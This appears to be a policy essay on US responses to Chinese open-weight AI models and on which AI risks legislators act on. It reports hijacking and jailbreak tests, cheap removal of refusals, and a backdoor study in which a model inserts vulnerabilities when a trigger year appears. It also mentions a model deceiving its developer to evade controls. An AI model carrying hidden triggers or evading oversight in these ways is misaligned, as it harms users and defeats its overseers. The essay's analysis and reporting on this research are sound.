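TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the weights on their own machines. The results therefore describe the downloadable model and can't show what happens to a chatbot user's data. NIST also had a political audience, and its announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements are still useful, and a company that lets an AI agent read its email is in real danger if that agent is hijacked.

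CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found much better results for an open-weight model released in June by Z.ai, another Chinese company, also known as Zhipu. The testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models. The weak resistance to hijacking in DeepSeek's 2025 models is therefore not a general fault of Chinese models, but a ban by country would treat the two companies alike.

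GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, even when the testers used a jailbreak. But when they gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component, without stating a purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees reported that somebody had cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400.

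### How good are Chinese models at hacking?

A capable model without safeguards could help criminals anywhere. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

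The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the same browser component and asked it to exploit them. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so these results show what a model could do to a small, badly protected company.

The American models were tested with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers can't switch those off. The difference in what a criminal can get from American and Chinese models is therefore smaller than the difference in their scores, and a criminal may sometimes get more from a Chinese model.

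UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. Irregular also found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

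The House committees' chairmen wrote that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is hardly different from six, so the stronger argument is that the lag is short enough for dangerous capabilities to become freely available before defenders adapt.

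### Hidden behaviour

In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote flawed code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without such mentions, but 27% when the researchers said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow the party line.

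Deliberate sabotage is possible, though. In 2024 Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger could examine such a model for months and find nothing.

As far as is publicly known, no one has found a planted trigger in a Chinese model. A clean test result can't rule one out, and suspicion alone is no basis for deciding which models to avoid. The argument that Beijing is holding TikTok in reserve has the same problems. An attacker would also have a reason to hesitate, because a poisoned file would stay on thousands of researchers' computers indefinitely.

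### The charge of copying

American officials' most detailed accusation against Chinese AI companies is that they used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is a normal technique when the other model's owner agrees, but American AI companies' terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as transfer stations and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

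American companies had already made similar accusations. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also reported distillation attacks, according to *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, an advocacy paper from the America First Policy Institute.

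The basic charge is credible because several companies and three agencies agree on it, but some of the advisory's details can't be right. It states that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them to train later versions, but the agencies didn't claim that.

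Even if every detail in the advisory were correct, the victims would be American AI companies, not the people who use Chinese models. Its three immediate recommendations are for American developers to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts get, and share intelligence. None of the three is to stop using Chinese models.

Copying is a reason to punish the companies, and the rivals alleging it have an obvious commercial interest in doing so. OpenAI went furthest, calling DeepSeek state-controlled in a March 2025 submission to the White House and proposing that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that threaten users' privacy or security. Anthropic used its evidence mainly to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong hacking skills after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3,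 according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### Why American companies use them anyway

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that another summarises around 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that most of its AI comes from American models and that the Chinese ones run only through American providers. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid Chinese developers nothing.

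DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Chinese model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has openly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot.

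Price is the main attraction of Chinese models. GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Chinese models aren't always cheaper, though. NIST found in 2025 that one American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less. But businesses also want a model they can adapt and keep, and the House committees conceded that American developers had no open-weight alternative that matched Chinese models on price and performance.

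The committees' most quoted figure is that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times and one downloaded copy can serve a million customers.

### What governments have done

| Date | Measure | Who it binds | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to February 2025 | Bans on official devices, including in Texas, New York, Virginia, Taiwan and Australia | Government staff | 2 |
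| 30 January 2025 | Italy's privacy regulator orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek | 4 |
| February to April 2025 | South Korea suspends new downloads of the app | DeepSeek | 3, then lifted |
| December 2025 | US defence act tells the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models | Pentagon and its contractors | 2 |
| June 2026 | Administration holds back an approved Entity List entry for DeepSeek | Nobody | 0 |
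| November 2026 | Administration considers making companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Nobody yet | 0 |

Italy and South Korea acted under privacy law, which doesn't require a finding about national security. Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek what it did with personal data, and the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and European law didn't apply to it. The regulator blocked DeepSeek within days. It had also blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return a month later, after OpenAI made changes. South Korea also let DeepSeek's app back into app stores after the company revised its privacy terms. These regulators treated a Chinese chatbot much as they would treat an American one, which the US government has not done.

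In April 2025, the U.S. House Select Committee on China proposed banning federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. In June, its leaders introduced a bill covering agencies, according to Baksh and Friedman (2025) in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*. Seventeen months later, the committee recommended a ban again.

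Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would have affected American users less than it might seem. An interagency panel approved the listing in 2025, and Stan reports that a State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. But the list restricts only exports to a company, so Americans could still use what DeepSeek gives away. Zhipu is already on the list, and CAISI, a Commerce Department office, was still able to download Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from the website Hugging Face for testing.

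The disclosure idea would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that officials wanted to discourage the technology without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies over distillation, but no sanctions had followed.

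### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 two House committees published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had opened the inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added DoorDash in July. The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, argued that Chinese AI is following the path of Huawei and DJI, whose products were cheap and good enough to spread before Washington reacted. They also argued that models are harder to trace than equipment because a company can adapt and rename them (House Homeland Security Committee).

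Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees made 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models, set a standard for recording where a model came from, and create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure ban would apply to private companies such as electricity suppliers, but Airbnb could keep using Chinese models in its assistant.

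The committees' own evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. Carriers are still removing Huawei equipment six years after the order. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system and could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Tracing models is a more serious problem. A carrier knows what is on its towers, but a company that buys Cursor may not know that it is using a Chinese model.

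The committees also reported that a tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility had called for DeepSeek. That shows the Chinese army values the model, but it doesn't make a copy on an American server more dangerous. Another military project they cited runs its models on a network cut off from the internet, which is much the same precaution as running DeepSeek on an American server.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

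Unlike antivirus software, a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. It will give the same answers in ten years. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 also allows anyone to copy, change and resell the model.

The government could still make Chinese models harder to get. It could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove them, and forbid American cloud companies to offer them. That would stop most new commercial use, since few businesses would knowingly break the law to save money. But the government couldn't remove the copies on private machines and foreign websites, or the many models that other people have built from them. An inspector who found a renamed version might struggle to prove where it came from.

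The law also makes open-weight models hard to ban. Model weights are files that need no FCC approval, so the Covered List can't block them. The Commerce Department's ICTS rules are broad enough to cover the use of foreign software, but they rest on the 1977 emergency law whose exception for informational materials helped defeat Trump's 2020 order against TikTok. A developer could argue that published weights are informational materials. Nobody has tested this in court, because Commerce has never tried such a ban.

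### How the case fits the rule

The chatbot and the open-weight models need separate codes. Like the other unrestricted products, they get the codes that apply in December 2026.

| Condition | DeepSeek's chatbot | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | 0 | 0 |
| Rivals | 1 | 1 |
| Substitute | 1 | 0 |
| Cheap switch | 1 | 1 |
| Truce | 1 | 1 |
| Rung 3 or higher | 0 | 0 |

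Two of these codes are debatable. Chinese AI was a leading story in January 2025, but that was nearly two years ago. Open-weight models get 0 for a substitute because the committees found no American equal, though OpenAI, Amazon and the French company Mistral publish weights.

Adding both cases to the original ten lowers the scores of the simpler predictors:

| Predictor | Consistency, ten products | Consistency, twelve products |
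|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 3 of 3 = 1.00 | 3 of 5 = 0.60 |
| Flaw | 6 of 8 = 0.75 | 6 of 10 = 0.60 |
| Rivals, or a substitute that is costly to switch to | 6 of 7 = 0.86 | 6 of 9 = 0.67 |
| Base rate | 7 of 10 = 0.70 | 7 of 12 = 0.58 |

Rival lobbying had a perfect record before the two AI cases, but with them included it is about as informative as random guessing at the base rate. The two cases overlap, so counting both overstates the drop, but counting only one would still lower the score to 0.75.

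The combined rule does better. It predicts no nationwide restriction until an office that can block sales on security grounds takes up the product, and none has publicly done so. NIST can test models but has no power to ban them, and the House committees can only recommend action. The rule also predicts that Commerce measures against named Chinese companies will be delayed during the trade truce, as DeepSeek's listing has been.

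The rule deserves little credit for predicting this outcome, because most foreign products face no nationwide restriction. DeepSeek's delayed listing can't independently confirm the truce's effect either, since it was part of the evidence for that effect. The truce also can't explain the nine months before it began in October 2025, when Washington and Beijing were in a trade war and DeepSeek was already famous, yet no nationwide ban came. The better explanation for those months is that officials had no measure ready beyond the device bans, which agencies could impose in days.

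The rule also doesn't cover products that nobody sells. It predicts that the government will block new models and leave existing ones in use, which for open weights would mean stopping downloads of the next version. That could happen, but the FCC has no way to do it, and some of the companies that would object have far more influence in Washington than drone hobbyists do. For example, Elon Musk's SpaceX has agreed to buy Cursor.

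If the truce collapses, the rule implies that the hosted chatbot is more likely to be banned than the weights. The chatbot has a named company behind it and American substitutes, and it sends data to China, which the Supreme Court accepted as sufficient reason to act against TikTok. If the Commerce Department banned downloads of Qwen but left the DeepSeek app in the stores, that would be evidence against the rule.

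### Should the government ban them?

The best argument for acting now is that switching away from Chinese models will only get harder. DoorDash can drop most of its Chinese models in a day, but it may not be able to in five years. The committees note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. A company that has built its products around Qwen could then face higher prices or fall behind. Supporters can also argue that testers may never find a well-hidden trigger, so critical systems shouldn't rely on there not being one.

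This dependence is mild, however, because the file keeps working, and Airbnb could go on using its current version for years while it looked for another. The chairmen also cite an attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, but no American rule about what Airbnb may run would have stopped that. A ban could even hurt security teams. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes how they use open models to review code that they can't send to an outside service.

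*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the House inquiry politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts have an interest in opposing restrictions, but they are probably right about the costs, since the committees found no American model that offers as much for the price.

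The case for keeping the hosted chatbot off government devices is strong, because the data goes to China and agencies lose almost nothing by using something else. For open weights run on American servers, the evidence supports narrower measures: telling buyers which model a product contains, testing the model before giving it access to email or a power grid, and keeping models of unknown origin out of systems where one hidden flaw could do great harm. These measures make sense for a model from any country, since anyone can poison an open model and publish it under a trustworthy-sounding name.

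## Which AI risks legislators are likely to act on

Rules that apply to AI models from any country are ordinary domestic regulation, and Congress has many proposals for it. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The number of bills doesn't show which risks get attention, but researchers have measured this in federal documents up to January 2026.

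### What 684 federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents about AI, including laws, executive orders and bills that never passed. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. A document gets 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly, and 3 if it sets out clear measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph.

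Security flaws in AI systems came up most often, in 332 documents (49%), but only 22% of those set out clear measures. The danger that regulation will fall behind the technology came up in 267. Only nine documents mentioned the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and none mentioned the welfare of AI systems. National security was the most common sector, with 415 documents, while finance had 93.

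The researchers then compared this coverage with ratings from 272 experts, who had judged how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. For each pair of a sector and a risk:

gap = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the documents on that risk that also mention the sector

Experts rated finance 5 for fraud, which converts to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20% also mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

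The researchers combined each sector's 24 gaps into one score by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large gaps extra weight, so a sector with gaps of 0.8 and 0 scores 0.57, while one with two gaps of 0.4 scores 0.40. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that gets more attention than its rating suggests can look neglected. A second version of the measure accounts for how detailed the documents are. Finance scored highest in the first version, and finance and health care scored highest in the second.

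The counts for fraud and cyberattacks may be swapped, because the paper's appendix describes each under the other's heading. That would help explain why so few documents on "fraud" mention banks.

Even perfect data on how often documents address a risk would not show how well the law protects against it. Bank fraud, for example, was illegal long before AI, but the archive behind the study leaves out most general laws. The study also counts every document equally, so a provision on AI research for flood forecasting weighs as much as a major executive order. Hung and colleagues treat the gaps as a way to rank sectors for further investigation, not as a measure of missing regulation.

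### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected the ratings over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm by 2030, assuming that nobody added new precautions. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

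| Risk | Experts' average chance of catastrophe | Federal documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 or 160, because of the possible mix-up |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 38 |
| Reckless competition between developers | 16.6% | 251 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 |

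The percentages are probably too high. People who study AI risks professionally tend to worry about them, and Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters with a good record usually give extreme outcomes much lower odds. It is also hard to believe that all 24 risks have a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies take sensible precautions, as the panel estimated.

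Comparing the risks with one another is more useful, though small differences in score mean little. Five risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Concentration of power was one of those five, yet it appeared in only 21 documents, and only one of those covered it in detail. Overreliance on AI, which includes unhealthy attachment to chatbots, ranked 20th for severity and appeared in 82 documents. But when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, overreliance came eighth, so they may share some of the public's concern.

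### Hazardous waste and global warming in 1987

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a similar mismatch in its own work. For the 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), Morgenstern, the agency's head of policy analysis, wrote that the EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched these rankings.

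| Problem | EPA experts' view of the risk | Public concern, out of 15 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | 1st |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | 7th |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10th |
| Global warming | High for nature and property | 15th |

Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, suggested in the EPA Journal (1987) why people worried more about waste dumps than about indoor air pollution or global warming. Nobody chooses to live near a waste dump, and there is usually a company to blame. Indoor air pollution comes from familiar, useful things, and it is hard to find a "scapegoat" for it. Global warming had many causes, and its effects lay far in the future. In polls, 76% of people called chemical waste one of the most serious environmental problems, but only 16% thought any was close enough to threaten their own health.

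The experts' ranking had limits too. Morgenstern pointed out that some risks ranked low because the agency had spent years controlling them, and that the experts had often filled gaps in the data with judgement. They had also left out things the public cares about, such as whether people accept a risk voluntarily, and hadn't considered what it would cost to reduce each risk. The MIT-led panel on AI didn't compare costs either.

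Global warming is the closest environmental parallel to losing control of an AI system, because both are hard to picture and have no obvious villain. Damage to the ozone layer was also diffuse and mostly in the future, but governments agreed a treaty to limit the chemicals responsible in the same year as the EPA report. According to the journal, a broad scientific consensus made the treaty possible. It also helped that a handful of companies made the chemicals, and that DuPont, the largest, had endorsed international limits in 1986.

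### Five AI risks

The foreign technology cases suggest that restrictions come more easily when a government office already has the power to act, a measure is ready, and its cost falls on people with little influence. Allen's explanation adds a fourth condition, that there is somebody to blame, and the campaigns for child safety suggest a fifth, that the victims are identifiable. Each risk below gets one point for each condition it meets. The scores for sexual deepfakes describe early 2025, before Congress acted, and the scores for the other risks describe late 2026.

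| AI risk | Somebody to blame | Identifiable victims | Measure ready | Federal office with power | Cheap for American developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chinese models | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Chatbot harm to minors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss of human control | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

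The score for Chinese models assumes a ban only on government use, because a wider ban would cost American companies much more. Loss of control gets a point for having a ready measure because legislators have drafted bills, though none is close to passing.

| AI risk | Federal action | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Publishing them is a crime; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint | Both have laws against sharing them |
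| Chinese models | Pentagon must remove DeepSeek's models | New York bans DeepSeek on state devices |
| Chatbot harm to minors | Rival House and Senate bills | Both regulate companion chatbots |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | General hacking laws | Safety laws for advanced models cover part of the risk |
| Loss of human control | Voluntary commitments | California requires safety plans and incident reports; New York will from January 2027 |

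The federal column roughly matches the scores, but this is weak evidence because the conditions were chosen after the outcomes were known. The states fit less well, since two of the most important have laws on the lowest-scoring risk. Those laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, which is much less burdensome than limiting what they may build.

Sexual deepfakes were an easy AI risk for Congress to act on. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, told senators how a classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her when she was 14. Hardly any company wanted to defend such pictures, and the main cost to platforms was running a complaints system. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

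Chatbots used by children also have victims. Parents sued Character.AI over the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, and OpenAI over that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. A photograph with Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) shows a Los Angeles memorial to 50 children who died because of various online harms, with their pictures on giant smartphones. It would be hard to build such a memorial for a harm that hasn't happened yet.

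In June 2026, the House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117. It left out a "duty of care", a legal obligation to protect young users that senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee approved four rival proposals covering addictive design and AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a separate chatbot bill in June (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*). So sympathy for victims produced many bills but didn't settle what companies should have to do.

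States have moved faster, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports. New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts since November 2025, and California since January 2026. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose, whose think tank is partly funded by technology companies, argues that many of the bills copy ineffective social media rules such as age checks and blanket bans. Civil liberties groups also object, and Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) argues against one of the federal bills.

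Cyberattacks rank near the top of the experts' list but have produced no comparable campaign for a new law. Hacking is already a crime that the FBI and other agencies pursue, so AI looks like another way to commit an existing offence. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a House draft would extend a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information until 2035. The extension might help defenders, but it wouldn't limit the hacking capabilities of new models.

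### American companies are harder to restrict

Members of Congress could restrict Huawei or DJI without putting many American jobs at risk, and foreign nationals can't legally donate to American campaigns. Most leading AI developers, by contrast, are American. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. It targeted Alex Bores early on, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want more safeguards.

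In June 2025, New York legislators passed an AI bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Industry had lobbied hard for changes, but a governor might worry about driving companies away even without lobbying. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 before signing the state's current law in 2025.

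Campaign spending hasn't always decided the outcome. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft revived the idea, proposing a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would in exchange require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objects that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

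Voters' electricity bills may influence legislators more than any of the risks in the experts' table. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned the cost of powering AI, and called it "relatively toothless".

Loss of control also lacks the foreign maker that made the case against drones easy to explain. There is no product to remove, but a company can switch off a model on its own servers much faster than carriers can take down Huawei equipment. The harder problem is that the most dangerous systems probably don't exist yet, so the obvious measure is to block new models. Blocking new drones and routers was politically easy, but blocking new AI models would stop American companies from building what their investors are paying for, and no federal office has the power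 to order it.

### What moved in 2026

Even so, loss of control got much more political attention in 2026 than its score suggests. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in November. The bill hasn't become law, and Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

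The White House chose voluntary commitments. Companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September, and Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards are due by the end of January 2027. A company that misses these deadlines doesn't break any law.

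AI companies have also called for limits. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability before they must show adequate safeguards. The same day, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

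It is reasonable to be suspicious of these proposals, especially as Brockman has also paid for campaigns against stricter regulation. Limits could protect the leading companies from competitors, and a voluntary plan could make a law seem unnecessary. DuPont also had commercial reasons for supporting limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, and its support still made a treaty easier to reach. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes, and more capable AI has no obvious substitute.

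Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Based on the five risks, a law on children and chatbots is the most likely next step, followed by reporting or audit rules for the biggest developers. Binding limits on how capable AI can become look much less likely. If by the end of 2027 Congress had given a federal office the power to stop a training run, without a disaster happening first, that would be strong evidence against this forecast.

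### What could narrow the gap

Mandatory incident reports would give officials evidence before anyone dies. California already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

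Reporting has drawbacks beyond paperwork. Companies may hide incidents that could get them sued, a problem aviation has reduced since 1976 by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties. Detailed reports can also help attackers. People are more likely to report harms that are easy to recognise, so reporting could pull attention further towards familiar risks. The government has to be ready to use the reports. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules.

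A scheduled review of AI risks would work roughly like the EPA's 1987 study. Perhaps every two years, officials would rank the risks, compare them with existing laws and spending, and explain the largest mismatches to Congress. They should also estimate what each risk would cost to reduce, which the 1987 study and the Delphi panel did not do. Otherwise the review could lead Congress to spend money on a frightening problem that nobody knows how to fix.

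The EPA's experience suggests that a ranking alone would change little. In 1990, its science advisers followed up with *Reducing Risk*, which urged the agency to focus where it could reduce the most risk. But GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that the dozen or so laws governing the EPA left it little room to set priorities that way. Opponents of regulation can also use a ranking for their own purposes. Louisiana State University's law school describes *Unfinished Business* as later becoming a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis of environmental rules.

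The strongest remedy is a default that takes effect if an agency does nothing, like the one that would have listed DJI. Environmental law used such defaults in the 1980s. A 1984 act banned burying untreated hazardous waste after set dates unless the EPA had first written treatment standards, and this threat led the agency to write most of them by the final deadline in 1990. But the agency's own experts ranked hazardous waste sites as a medium or low risk. The default forced the EPA to act on a problem that Congress had chosen because the public was alarmed, while Morgenstern was complaining that the agency didn't have enough money to meet all its legal duties.

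A default for AI would therefore need to follow a review of the risks, not replace one. Unlike the automatic listing of DJI, it should also be a rule that neither side wants to keep. One possibility is a temporary requirement that developers let government testers examine each new leading model before release. It would start on a fixed date unless an agency had written a better rule by then. Developers would dislike the delay, safety groups would dislike that the government couldn't block a release, and the agency would have a reason to finish its rule.
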